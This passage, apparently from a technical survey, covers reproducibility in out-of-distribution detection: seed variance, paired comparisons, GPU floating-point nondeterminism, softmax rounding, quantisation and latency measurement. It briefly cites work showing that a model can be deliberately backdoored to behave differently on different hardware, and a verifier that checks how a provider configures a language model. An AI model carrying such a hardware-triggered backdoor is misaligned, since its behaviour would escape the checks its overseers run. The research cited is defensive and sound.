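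These are accuracy results, and nobody in this test measured a detector. But a detector that uses a hosted model's outputs would receive the same faulty responses, and they could make it look better than it is. Suppose a detector can't tell normal from anomalous prompts at all, so its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the provider cuts off 20% of the responses to anomalous prompts, perhaps because those prompts call for longer answers, and none of the others. If the detector gives every cut-off response the highest score, its AUROC becomes

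$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

The detector has learned to recognise a fault in the service. On another provider, the apparent skill might disappear.

The detectors that can run depend on what the provider returns. Detectors that need internal activations, like those of Johnston and colleagues, generally require the weights. Some providers return token probabilities, which are enough for certain output-based detectors, while others return only text. If the weights are public, it is simplest to download them and run the model locally. If they aren't, the paper should give the provider, the exact version name, the dates and every setting, and the authors should save each raw response and any probabilities.

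Saved responses let others recompute the scores and check the AUROC after the model is no longer available, but they don't let anyone test new prompts. Authors can check whether the model changed during their experiment by sending the same set of prompts at the start and end. They should also mix normal and anomalous prompts in random order, so that any change in the service affects both groups.

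### The case for one shared checkpoint

When the weights are public, the way to compare detectors with the least compute is to run all of them on one checkpoint. Differences between their results then can't come from differences between networks. A new detector also needs no training run, and its results can be compared directly with published ones.

The amount of computation is also small, because many detectors can share stored features. Features for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up about 100 megabytes, at 512 features per image and four bytes per feature. Features for the 1.28 million ImageNet training images take up about 10.5 gigabytes, at 2,048 per image. Once a team has saved the training and test features, it can try another value of $k$ without running the network again.

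Public weights also make results easy to check with other software. The PyTorch-OOD documentation includes a script that reruns the ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues using a pre-trained ResNet-50 from torchvision.

The drawback is that researchers keep choosing detectors and settings that work on this one network, so Krumpl and colleagues call for benchmarks to use many networks. SCALE had the best average rank across their 56 networks, but that rank was 5.15 out of 21, so about four other detectors beat it on a typical network.

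### How OpenOOD handles the choice

OpenOOD v1.5 compromises between repeated training and single checkpoints. For each of its three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times and reported the mean and standard deviation for each detector. Other teams can test on the same three networks. For the full ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, they used single pre-trained checkpoints, mostly from torchvision. The AUROCs below are for the near-OOD datasets.

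| Normal data | Network | Runs | Accuracy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 3 | 95.06 ± 0.30 | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 84.20 ± 2.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 3 | 77.25 ± 0.10 | 80.18 ± 0.15 | 58.69 ± 0.09 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 3 | 86.37 ± 0.08 | 81.57 ± 0.17 | 61.93 ± 0.51 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 (V1) | 1 | 76.18 | 71.10 | 55.44 |

On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector varies far less across the three networks here than in the experiments of Szyc and colleagues, where its AUROC on house numbers spread over 50 points. The Mahalanobis detector varies twelve times as much on the same networks, so stable results with one detector are little evidence that another will be stable.

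The standard deviations are very uncertain because each is estimated from only three runs. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured one. A reported ±0.20 is therefore compatible with a true value from about 0.10 to 1.26 points.

Mean results seem to be reproducible from the training recipe. Xiong and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18s with three seeds and compared the max-logit results with those of Zhang and colleagues. On the near datasets for CIFAR-10, their AUROC was 87.54%, compared with 87.52% for Zhang and colleagues, although their accuracy was about half a point lower. The largest AUROC difference across the three benchmarks was 1.1 points, on the far datasets for CIFAR-100. A team without the original files therefore has a reasonable chance of matching an average over several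 runs, at least for this detector and with a fully documented recipe.

The ImageNet results have no standard deviations, so we can't tell whether ASH's 0.8-point lead over ReAct on the near datasets would hold after retraining. Results for detectors that require special training are even harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used official checkpoints where they could, and otherwise fine-tuned the torchvision network for 30 passes through the data. Differences between those detectors can therefore come from the starting weights or the length of training as well as from the method.

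### Separating the detector's randomness from the network's

Some detectors add randomness of their own, so a single standard deviation can mix two sources of variation. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*. Their detector is a small additional network that takes a ResNet's features as input and has an adjustable curve on each of its connections. Training on normal images changes each curve only near the feature values those images produce. The detector then compares the trained curves with their untrained versions, and an input is probably anomalous if the two barely differ at its feature values.

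The starting curves are random, so the detector has its own seed. Canevaro and colleagues ran it with five seeds on each of OpenOOD's three CIFAR-10 networks. The average AUROCs for the five seeds ranged from 94.02% to 94.17%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. The standard deviation between networks was roughly ten times as large, at 0.53 points, so they concluded that the detector's randomness is negligible.

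The network probably affects the results more than the detector's seed does, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 0.05 describes averages over three networks and six anomalous datasets, which vary less than single results, while the 0.53 is a typical standard deviation on a single dataset. If the detector's seed acts independently on each network, its effect on one network's six-dataset average is about $0.05 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 0.09$ points. The network's effect on that average could be much smaller than 0.53, because ups and downs on different datasets partly cancel. The ratio between the two effects may be closer to three or five than to ten.

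The detector is also this stable only with well-chosen settings. Canevaro and colleagues normally divide the CIFAR-10 training images into ten groups and train a separate copy on each. With a single group, the AUROC was 46.08 ± 15.58%.

Extra detector seeds can't replace extra networks. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 points between networks and 0.1 between detector seeds on the same network. With $J$ networks and $K$ detector seeds on each, the average result has a standard error of

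$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{J} + \frac{0.1^2}{JK}}$$

With three networks and one seed each, this is 0.294 points. Running five seeds on each network reduces it only to 0.290, while using the same 15 runs on 15 networks would reduce it to 0.132. A paper that reports "15 runs" should therefore say how many networks it used.

### Comparing two detectors on the same networks

When two detectors run on the same networks, the right quantity to analyse is the difference between them on each network. Suppose detector A's AUROC minus detector B's is +2.0, −0.5 and +1.5 points on three checkpoints trained from different seeds. The mean difference is 1.0 point, and the standard deviation is

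$$s = \sqrt{\frac{(2.0-1.0)^2 + (-0.5-1.0)^2 + (1.5-1.0)^2}{2}} \approx 1.32$$

For three networks, the multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution is 4.30, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is

$$1.0 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{1.32}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.0 \pm 3.3$$

or about −2.3 to 4.3 points. A may be better by several points or worse by two, so these results don't establish a ranking. A team with only the first checkpoint would have reported a clear two-point win for A, and a team with only the second would have reported a narrow win for B.

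If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with ten networks. A team planning such an experiment should train more than that, because if the true lead is 1.0 point, an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero requires about 16 networks.

Ignoring the pairing can hide a real difference. Suppose detector A scores 90.0%, 92.0% and 94.0% on three networks, and detector B scores 89.0%, 91.1% and 92.9%. A leads by about a point every time, and the paired interval is 0.75 to 1.25. A test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated compares that lead with the much larger variation between networks, and its interval runs from about −3.5 to 5.5. Canevaro and colleagues used a test of this kind, Welch's t-test, although every detector on their CIFAR benchmarks ran on the same three networks. Papers should report the AUROC for each network, because a paired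 comparison can't be calculated from the means and standard deviations alone.

Canevaro and colleagues' detector averaged 83.44% on CIFAR-100, and an earlier detector, NAC, averaged 83.36%. A lead of 0.08 points, averaged over three networks, is no basis for a ranking, although they describe their detector as outperforming all previous methods on this benchmark. On ImageNet its lead over NAC was a more impressive 2.2 points, but only one checkpoint was available.

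### When retraining costs too much

One objection to requiring several training runs from every detector paper is that it would restrict research on large models to a few companies. Few research groups can train a large network once, let alone 16 times. Even torchvision's V2 ResNet-50, which is small by current standards, took 600 passes through 1.28 million images.

Testing a detector on several existing public checkpoints is a partial remedy that requires no training. Xiong and colleagues, for example, tested three ResNet-50s trained with different recipes, torchvision's two and one from the timm library. NNGuide beat the energy detector on all three, by 4.0, 12.9 and 1.1 points. It beat GEN by 3.4 points on torchvision's V1, but lost to it by 16.7 on V2 and by 1.1 on the timm network. A team that tested only V1 would not have discovered that the ranking of NNGuide and GEN depends on the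 checkpoint.

Public checkpoints usually differ in training recipe, and often in architecture too, so they don't show how much a result would vary with the seed. They also aren't a random sample, so the confidence interval above doesn't apply to them. It is better to report the difference between detectors on each checkpoint and the number of checkpoints on which the ranking held. Authors should choose the checkpoints before they see any results, because with dozens available, they could probably find three that favour their detector.

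Another low-compute option is to fine-tune one public checkpoint several times with different seeds. The resulting networks share most of their training, so they probably vary less than networks trained from scratch. They can still show that a detector is unstable, as Szyc and colleagues found for the maximum softmax probability when they fine-tuned BERT.

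## When hardware changes detection scores

A second team with the same checkpoint, code and test images may still get slightly different scores on another processor. For an image classifier running in 32-bit arithmetic, the differences are usually far too small to change a published AUROC. They can matter at lower precision, with certain detectors, and especially when the team retrains the network.

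### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. To work out (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4, it rounds 1000.4 to 1000, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 1000 again. For 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4), it first gets 0.8, then rounds 1000.8 to 1001.

Every feature and logit in a network is a sum of many products, and a GPU splits such a sum into parts that it can add in parallel. The chip's design fixes some of the order in which the products are added. As Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the matrix hardware in NVIDIA's A100 adds eight products at a time to a running total when it works in bfloat16, and other GPU generations can group them differently. Software determines the rest of the order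 by dividing the sum according to the matrix sizes and number format, so the order can change with the library version or the batch size (the number of inputs the network processes together). Chips also have their own approximations for functions such as exponentials and square roots.

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) filled a 100-by-100 matrix with the value 0.01 and added up the squares of its entries, which should give exactly 1. An A100 gave 0.99999994 and the newer H100 gave 0.99999905.

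The effect on a trained classifier is similar in size. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) shows a clothing image that a network labels a shirt with confidence 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD one. In a borderline case, the confidence was 0.50000011 on the Intel processors and 0.49999996 on the AMD one, where the label changed to "coat". Schlögl and colleagues tested 75 platforms and attribute most deviations on CPUs to differences in the use of instructions that process several numbers at once. On GPUs, the main cause was the software choosing between convolution algorithms while the program is running.

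### Repeating scores on one GPU and matching them on another

Identical scores are much easier to reproduce on one GPU than across two kinds of GPU. Cankaya ran language models repeatedly on NVIDIA GPUs without any determinism settings. The outputs were bit-for-bit identical as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. Outputs also matched exactly between A100s from two cloud companies.

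The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Their software used atomic additions, in which each thread adds to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on which threads are faster. One of these models became repeatable with different software for the same step.

A user can sometimes choose between speed and repeatability. NVIDIA (2026), in *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL*, describes three settings for the summation routine in one of its libraries:

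- `not_guaranteed` allows atomic additions, so repeated runs may differ slightly.
- `run_to_run`, the default, adds in a fixed tree-shaped order and gives identical results on the same GPU with the same launch configuration.
- `gpu_to_gpu` also gives identical results on different GPUs.

These settings cover only one routine, and a network uses many others. If the only step reported in a paper is enabling deterministic mode, its results are probably repeatable on one type of GPU but may not match on another.

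Automatic tuning is another obstacle. Some software times several versions of a calculation on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same search on an A100, an L40S and an H100 for nine matrix shapes. The search selected the same version on all three GPUs for only three of the shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the result for one of the nine shapes because two versions were almost equally fast.

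Some systems that share a GPU between cloud customers divide a job differently depending on how much of the chip is free, and customers can't see this happening. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with VITAMIN-E*, found that this can change the output, while systems that don't change the division gave identical bits in 1,000 trials. An operation that is repeatable on one manufacturer's chips may not be on another's. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), 10,000 runs of one operation with repeated index values gave the same output every time on NVIDIA hardware and three different outputs on AMD hardware.

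Number format and precision may be more important to report than the GPU model. Cankaya found that they had the largest effect, followed by the software for the attention layers and then the GPU model. On an A100, moving from version 11.8 of NVIDIA's CUDA software to version 12.1 changed a language model's internal activations by 1% to 5%, but moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. A team trying to reproduce the results may not need the same GPU if it has the full specification. Cankaya wrote a CPU program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs, and in one test it matched all 71 million intermediate values from an attention block.

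### How far rounding can move AUROC and FPR95

Suppose that changing the processor moves no image's score by more than $\varepsilon$. A normal score $u_i$ and an anomalous score $v_j$ can each move by $\varepsilon$, in opposite directions, so the gap between them changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. Pairs further apart than that keep their order. AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, so it can change by at most the share of close pairs:

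$$\bigl|\text{AUROC}' - \text{AUROC}\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{\#\{(i,j) : |v_j - u_i| \le 2\varepsilon\}}{mn}$$

A test set of 1,000 normal and 1,000 anomalous images gives a million pairs of one normal and one anomalous image. If 200 of those pairs have scores close enough for a hardware change to reverse their order, AUROC can change by at most 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points. The actual change will usually be much smaller, because some swaps raise AUROC and others lower it.

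A team can estimate the limit from the published scores. Suppose 2% of pairs have nearest-neighbour distances within 0.01 of each other, and that these small gaps are evenly spread. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.000001, the share of pairs within $2\varepsilon$ is

$$2\% \times \frac{0.000002}{0.01} = 0.0004\%$$

This is too small to show in an AUROC with two decimal places. In the same example, a two-point discrepancy would require an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.005, which is 5,000 times larger.

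A similar limit holds for FPR95. Suppose the threshold is the score below which 95% of normal images fall. If every normal score moves by at most $\varepsilon$, so does this threshold. An anomalous score can also move by $\varepsilon$, so only anomalies within $2\varepsilon$ of the original threshold can cross it:

$$\bigl|\text{FPR95}' - \text{FPR95}\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{\#\{j : |v_j - \tau| \le 2\varepsilon\}}{n}$$

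Here $\tau$ is the original threshold and $n$ is the number of anomalies. If three of 10,000 anomalies are that close, FPR95 can change by at most 0.03 percentage points. If the second team keeps the original threshold instead of recalculating it, only scores within $\varepsilon$ of $\tau$ can cross it. Under the other convention for FPR95, the same argument applies with the classes swapped.

Both limits depend on a realistic $\varepsilon$, which is easy to underestimate. Cooper and colleagues warn that modern NVIDIA GPUs typically run nominally 32-bit matrix multiplications in a format called TF32 unless the user disables it. TF32 rounds the inputs to 10 binary digits after the leading one instead of 23, which is about 8,000 times coarser. An older GPU without TF32 would use the full 32 bits, so two teams could run the same script at quite different precisions.

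It is therefore best to measure $\varepsilon$ by scoring the same images on both processors, or at least by comparing a sample's scores with the published ones. Möller and colleagues show that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves differently on different devices, and a small $\varepsilon$ on ordinary images wouldn't rule that out.

### Softmax scores that round to exactly 1

The limit on AUROC is no comfort if a large share of pairs are nearly tied, as can happen with the maximum softmax probability. How soon the ties appear depends on the precision. Take a network with two classes whose logits differ by a margin $\Delta$. The larger probability is

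$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

Once $e^{-\Delta}$ is less than half the distance from 1 to the next number the computer can store, the denominator rounds to 1 and so does $p$. In 32-bit arithmetic that distance is $2^{-23}$, so the probability becomes exactly 1 when $\Delta$ exceeds $24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$. The same calculation gives the limits for other formats:

| Format | Largest useful margin |
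|---|---|
| 64-bit | 36.7 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 7.6 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 5.5 |

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives the same limits for 32-bit and bfloat16 arithmetic. The limits are slightly higher with more classes because the other classes' terms add up. Nine equally unlikely classes raise each limit by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

Only a few values are available just below the limit, so a tiny rounding difference between processors can create or break many ties at once.

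Accurate networks often reach these margins. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that its researchers stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space and noticed that the maximum softmax probability had become much worse at ranking images. They then compared three precisions, and the table shows their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

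| Precision | Convolutional: rounding errors | Convolutional: AUROC | Transformer: rounding errors | Transformer: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 41.54 | 91.98 | 92.16 | 69.30 |
| 32-bit | 1.47 | 93.73 | 81.79 | 85.85 |
| 64-bit | 0.00 | 93.73 | 1.88 | 94.90 |

These AUROCs measure how well the score separates correctly classified from misclassified CIFAR-10 images, so the effect on OOD detection could be larger or smaller. But the transformer's nine-point loss at the default 32-bit precision is alarming, especially as its classification accuracy stayed at 98.76% throughout. The convolutional network had no measurable loss in AUROC at 32 bits, which may be why the problem is easy to miss.

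The researchers recommend fixing this by converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax. *New Gravitational Wave Discoveries Enabled by Machine Learning* (2024) reports the same remedy for a network that separates astronomical signals from noise. Running the whole network in 64 bits more than doubled the running time, while converting only the final softmax added almost no time. Even then, the scores for most of the loudest signals rounded to exactly 1.

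Rearranging the formula avoids the problem without extra precision. If $\hat c$ is the predicted class, the score

$$s(x) = \log \sum_{c \ne \hat c} e^{\ell_c(x) - \ell_{\hat c}(x)}$$

equals $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which ranks images exactly as the maximum softmax probability would with unlimited precision. In the two-class case, margins of 20 and 30 give scores of −20 and −30. A team reproducing an old result should first run the original formula at the original precision, because the improved version may give a different AUROC from the published one.

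### Covariance matrices that magnify small errors

The Mahalanobis detector divides by the variance of the features in each direction, so a harmless error in a feature can become a large error in the score. Suppose the features vary with a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.00000001 along another, and an image lies one standard deviation from the class mean in each. It contributes 1 to the squared distance both times. Now another processor moves the image 0.00001 further from the mean along each direction:

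$$\frac{(1.00001)^2}{1} \approx 1.00002, \qquad \frac{(0.00011)^2}{0.00000001} = 1.21$$

The same rounding error changes one contribution by 0.00002 and the other by 0.21.

Inverting the covariance matrix also adds error. As a rule of thumb, the relative error can be as large as the rounding error multiplied by the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. Here the ratio is $10^8$ and the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the inverse may have no correct digits. In 64-bit arithmetic the error would be about one part in $10^8$.

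Detector code should compute the covariance and its inverse in 64 bits by default, since this takes little computing time for 512 features. The extra precision reduces rounding errors in those calculations but doesn't correct errors already in the features. Some detector code adds a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance, which limits the effect of both kinds of error.

### Measurements at lower precision

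The most direct test would be to run one OOD detector on two GPU models with the same weights, software and precision, and compare the AUROCs. No published study seems to have done this. *Unified Anomaly Detection methods on Edge Device using Knowledge Distillation and Quantization* (2024) states that moving from a CPU to a Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer, doesn't affect AUROC, but doesn't list separate values for the two. The claim is plausible at the same precision, given the limits above.

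There is more evidence on precision, which often depends on the hardware. Chips for phones, sensors and other small devices may run networks in 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. Converting a network to such a format is called quantisation. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested the language model LLaMA-7B, without fine-tuning, at three precisions. The normal data were sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews. The table gives AUROCs on a scale from 0 to 1.

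| Precision | Mahalanobis | Cosine distance | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 16-bit | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.893 | 0.331 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.228 |

Going from 32 to 16 bits lowered the Mahalanobis detector's score by 0.1 percentage points and the maximum softmax probability's by 1.2. At 8 bits, the Mahalanobis detector lost 3.6 points, as its share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.9% to 4.5%. It also fell behind cosine distance, so changing precision alone reversed the order of the two best detectors. The energy detector's score changed most, but at 0.368 it was already worse than guessing.

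More aggressive compression has larger and less predictable effects. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) evaluated OOD detection on models that link images and text, quantised to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC fell by at most 5% of its original value for one large model and by up to 25% for a smaller one, depending on the quantisation method.

In other studies, the detector is itself an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal inputs. In *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), quantising an autoencoder for machine sounds lowered its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.86. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) reports a change of less than 0.12% for heart recordings on a Raspberry Pi 4.

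The conversion software can matter as much as the number of bits. In the Jetson study, AUROC fell by a reported 0.11 when PyTorch converted the network to 8 bits for a CPU, but by only 0.02 when NVIDIA's TensorRT converted it for the Jetson. The study attributes the smaller drop to TensorRT's quantisation method. A reader who saw only the device names might have blamed the CPU. A paper that reports results from a low-precision chip should therefore name the converter and its settings, and publish the converted network along with the original.

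### Detectors that read generated text

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from its logits, and every later token depends on the earlier ones. If a rounding difference swaps the order of the two tokens with the highest logits, the rest of the response may change. A detector that scores the response then receives a different input, and $\varepsilon$ is no longer small for that prompt.

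A language model's responses often change with the GPU when it computes in 16 bits. Cooper and colleagues ran three language models on four problem sets, using A100, L40S and H100 GPUs and always choosing the most likely next token. Depending on the model and problem set, 31% to 100% of the responses differed between at least two of the GPUs. When the models kept 16-bit weights but computed in 32 bits, the share fell to 0.51% or less.

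Their measurements explain why the difference is so large. Near a tie, the share of tokens whose top two logits are within a small distance $\delta$ of each other is roughly $0.1\,\delta$. Changing the GPU typically moved the gap between the top two by 0.063 in 16-bit arithmetic. Only moves towards a tie can swap them, so the chance of a swap is about

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.1 \times 0.063 \approx 0.003$$

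per token. Over 500 tokens, the chance of at least one swap is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00315)^{500} \approx 79\%$$

In 32-bit arithmetic the gap moved by about 0.00003, which gives a chance of less than 0.1% for the same response.

Short answers can change too. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) asked one model "Did England lose a game in the 1966 World Cup?" on three combinations of software and GPU. The logits for "yes" and "no" differed across all three combinations, and the answer flipped on one of them.

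Different responses don't necessarily lower the AUROC. If the new responses are about as typical of the model as the old ones, some scores will rise and others will fall, and the changes will partly cancel. With 500 normal and 500 anomalous prompts and an AUROC of 0.9, the standard error from drawing entirely new prompts would be about one percentage point. New responses to the same prompts should usually change the AUROC less, but that change is still larger than many of the differences between detectors.

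Saving the responses, as with hosted models, avoids the problem. A second team can feed the saved text back through the model and score it with the detector, so one swapped token no longer affects the next. Cankaya used the same technique to compare GPUs. Detectors that read only activations on a fixed prompt, before the model generates anything, don't have this problem.

Responses can also differ because the prompt has changed. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that runs on different days could differ on up to 37.6% of prompts that otherwise gave identical responses. They fixed the date for their reported experiments.

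Hardware differences also weakened the detector in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which checks whether a company is running a language model with the promised settings by comparing its tokens with those from a trusted copy. More than 98% of tokens match when the settings are right. For one model, the detector was worse at detecting a small change in the randomness setting when the correctly configured runs came from both A100 and H200 GPUs than when the company and the trusted copy both used an H200, because ordinary differences between GPUs made normal behaviour more varied. This detector looks for small numerical deviations, so it is probably more sensitive to hardware than an OOD detector.

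### Why training is different

When a fixed network scores an image, rounding errors can build up during only one pass through the layers. In training, each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so a difference can keep growing. If a difference of one part in ten million doubled every 1,000 updates, it would be as large as the weights after about 23,000 updates, and training a CIFAR-10 classifier can take several hundred thousand.

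Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained 100 ResNet-50 models on CIFAR-10, half with identical seeds and half with different ones, all on the same type of GPU. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.020 with identical seeds and 0.027 with different ones. They concluded that GPU nondeterminism accounts for about 74% of the variation between runs and outweighs the effects of initial weights and data order.

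The percentage is misleading because it adds standard deviations from separate sources, when only variances can be added, and only if the sources are independent. Calculated from variances, the share would be about 55%. The sources may not be independent, though, since a rounding error early in training can change a run much as a new seed does. The table's accuracy and loss columns may also be swapped, because it gives the loss a standard deviation of only about 0.003, and accuracy usually varies less than loss. A standard deviation of 0.003 in accuracy, or 0.3 percentage points, would fit much better with the seed experiments described earlier, where the standard deviations on CIFAR-10 were about 0.3 points.

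Software has improved since then, and settings that force deterministic operations can now make training repeatable on one type of GPU, but not across types. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, used the same seed, software version and deterministic settings on three kinds of NVIDIA GPU, and the training runs still diverged. They note that networks trained on different GPUs can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

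Retraining a network on another GPU, even with the same seed, may change its anomaly detection results as much as using a different seed would. The retrained network is therefore best treated as a new network. Reporting the seed and the GPU model is useful, but it can't replace releasing the checkpoint.

Exact retraining on different GPUs is possible with enough effort. Srivastava and colleagues computed each step in 64 bits and rounded the result to 32, which removed most differences between GPUs. This fails when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as 0.4999 and 0.5001 do when rounding to whole numbers. So the first team to train the network recorded which way it had rounded in such cases, and the second team copied those choices. They reproduced the training of a ResNet-50 and of GPT-2, a small language model, exactly on all three GPUs. The effort is worthwhile when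 someone needs proof of how a network was trained, but a team that only wants to test a detector can download the weights.

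## When hardware determines the reported result: speed, memory and cost

A checkpoint usually gives almost the same AUROC on two GPUs, but it can take twice as long to run on one as on the other. Running time, memory use and energy depend on both the detector and the machine. If a paper reports 2 ms per image without naming the machine, a second team that measures 4 ms can't tell whether it made a mistake or used slower hardware.

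### Latency, throughput, memory and energy

Latency is the time between giving the system an input and receiving its output. Throughput is the number of inputs the system handles per second. GPUs usually process a batch of images in parallel, so one detector can have both higher throughput and higher latency than another. This couldn't happen if GPUs processed one image at a time, because each measure would then determine the other.

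Batzner, Heckler and König (2023), in *EfficientAD*, timed ten methods for finding defects in photographs of manufactured products. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, GCAD took 11 ms to process a single image and SimpleNet took 12 ms. In batches of 16, SimpleNet processed 194 images per second and GCAD processed 121.

The better choice depends on the use. If a camera delivers 50 images per second, the first image in a batch of 16 has to wait 300 ms for the last one to arrive, so it makes sense to process images one at a time, and GCAD is slightly faster that way. In an archive of a million images, nobody is waiting for any particular one, so the images can be batched. SimpleNet would then finish in 86 minutes and GCAD in 138.

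When images are processed in a batch, the latency for each image is the time the whole batch takes, not that time divided by the number of images. For SimpleNet, the batch takes 82 ms, so each image's result arrives after 82 ms, although dividing by the number of images gives 5 ms.

Energy is average power multiplied by time. If a GPU draws a constant 200 watts, SimpleNet uses 2.4 joules on a single image and about 1 joule per image in batches of 16. The real saving from batching would probably be smaller, because a busier GPU draws more power. Papers should also state whether an energy figure covers the GPU alone or the whole computer.

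Peak memory is the most memory the system occupies at any moment. Batzner and colleagues report the peak that PyTorch reserves on the GPU, which includes memory it keeps for reuse. Freeing memory after every layer would lower the peak but slow the network down, so they argue that papers should report memory and speed together. The number of weights is a poor measure of either. Among the methods they timed, S–T has 26 million weights and FastFlow has 92 million, yet S–T used 1,077 MB and took 75 ms, while FastFlow used 404 MB and took 17 ms. S–T applies its weights at many more positions in each image.

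### How to time a detector

The team should first fix and record the GPU and CPU models, the number format, the batch size, the input size and the software versions. Input size matters because the computation in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, and a 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32-by-32 one.

A paper should measure speed and accuracy on the same version of its detector. Batzner and colleagues timed every network in 16-bit arithmetic and checked that this left their own detector's results unchanged. They also turned off padding at the image edges, which saved 0.08 ms, and reported accuracy with the padding off.

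Speed measurements should exclude warm-up runs. The first passes are slow because the software is still loading routines, reserving memory and sometimes choosing between algorithms. If the first pass takes 2 seconds and the next 99 take 5 ms each, the average over all 100 is about 25 ms, five times as long as a typical pass. Batzner and colleagues ran 1,000 warm-up passes and then timed another 1,000.

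A program normally sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish, so a timer that doesn't account for this measures only the time taken to issue the instructions. In PyTorch, calling `torch.cuda.synchronize()` before starting the clock and again before stopping it prevents this error. Copying the result back to the CPU also makes the program wait. Batzner and colleagues timed from the start of the image's transfer to the GPU until the result was available on the CPU.

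The paper then has to say what the measured time covers. A user's wait may include reading the image from disk and decoding it, as well as the network's pass. Some papers time only the detector. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) starts timing after the network has computed its features, and *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) leaves out feature extraction because the detector it builds on extracts features in the same way. Timing only the detector is fair for comparing detectors on the same network, but it can exaggerate differences a user would never notice. If one detector adds 0.1 ms to a 5 ms pass and another adds 0.2 ms, the second takes twice as long by this measure but only about 2% longer when the pass is included.

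One-off set-up time should be reported separately from the time spent processing images. On CIFAR-10 with an H100 GPU, the detector in *TriScore* (2026) took 65.4 seconds, including 3.3 seconds of set-up. The set-up time wouldn't increase if the same detector processed ten times as many images.

The number of repeats also matters, and an average can hide rare delays. If 990 passes take 2 ms and ten take 50 ms, the average is only about 2.5 ms. The 50 ms passes matter most for a machine that has to stop a blade before it reaches someone's hand, so the paper should also give the 99th percentile or the maximum.

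Calculating a time instead of measuring it is also risky. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector of unsupported claims in a language model's answers that combines two networks. The paper's latency table gives the total as the time of the slower network, assuming that the two can run in parallel on separate GPUs. When the researchers ran both at once on two A100s in the same computer, the total was 33% higher. At that rate, a 198 ms network would take 263 ms alongside an 81 ms one, only 16 ms less than running them one after the other.

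### Which details matter for which claim

| Claim | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The AUROC is 95.48% | Number format and software versions; the GPU model seldom matters for a fixed image classifier |
| It takes 2 ms per image | Everything in the timing procedure above |
| It is faster than another detector | The same, with both detectors timed on one machine |
| It adds 20% to the running time | The network's time and the total, at a stated batch size |
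| It fits on an 8 GB GPU | Peak memory, including any stored training features |
| It is cheap to train | GPU model, number of GPUs and hours, including tuning runs |

"We used one GPU" is too vague to help readers check speed, memory or cost. *SABRE* (2026), on choosing OOD detectors under a budget, is more specific and names an RTX 5080 Laptop GPU with 16 GB of memory and Python 3.12.0. Readers can infer that the experiments fit on a laptop with that much GPU memory. These details aren't enough to check a reported latency, partly because manufacturers set different power limits for laptop GPUs of the same model.

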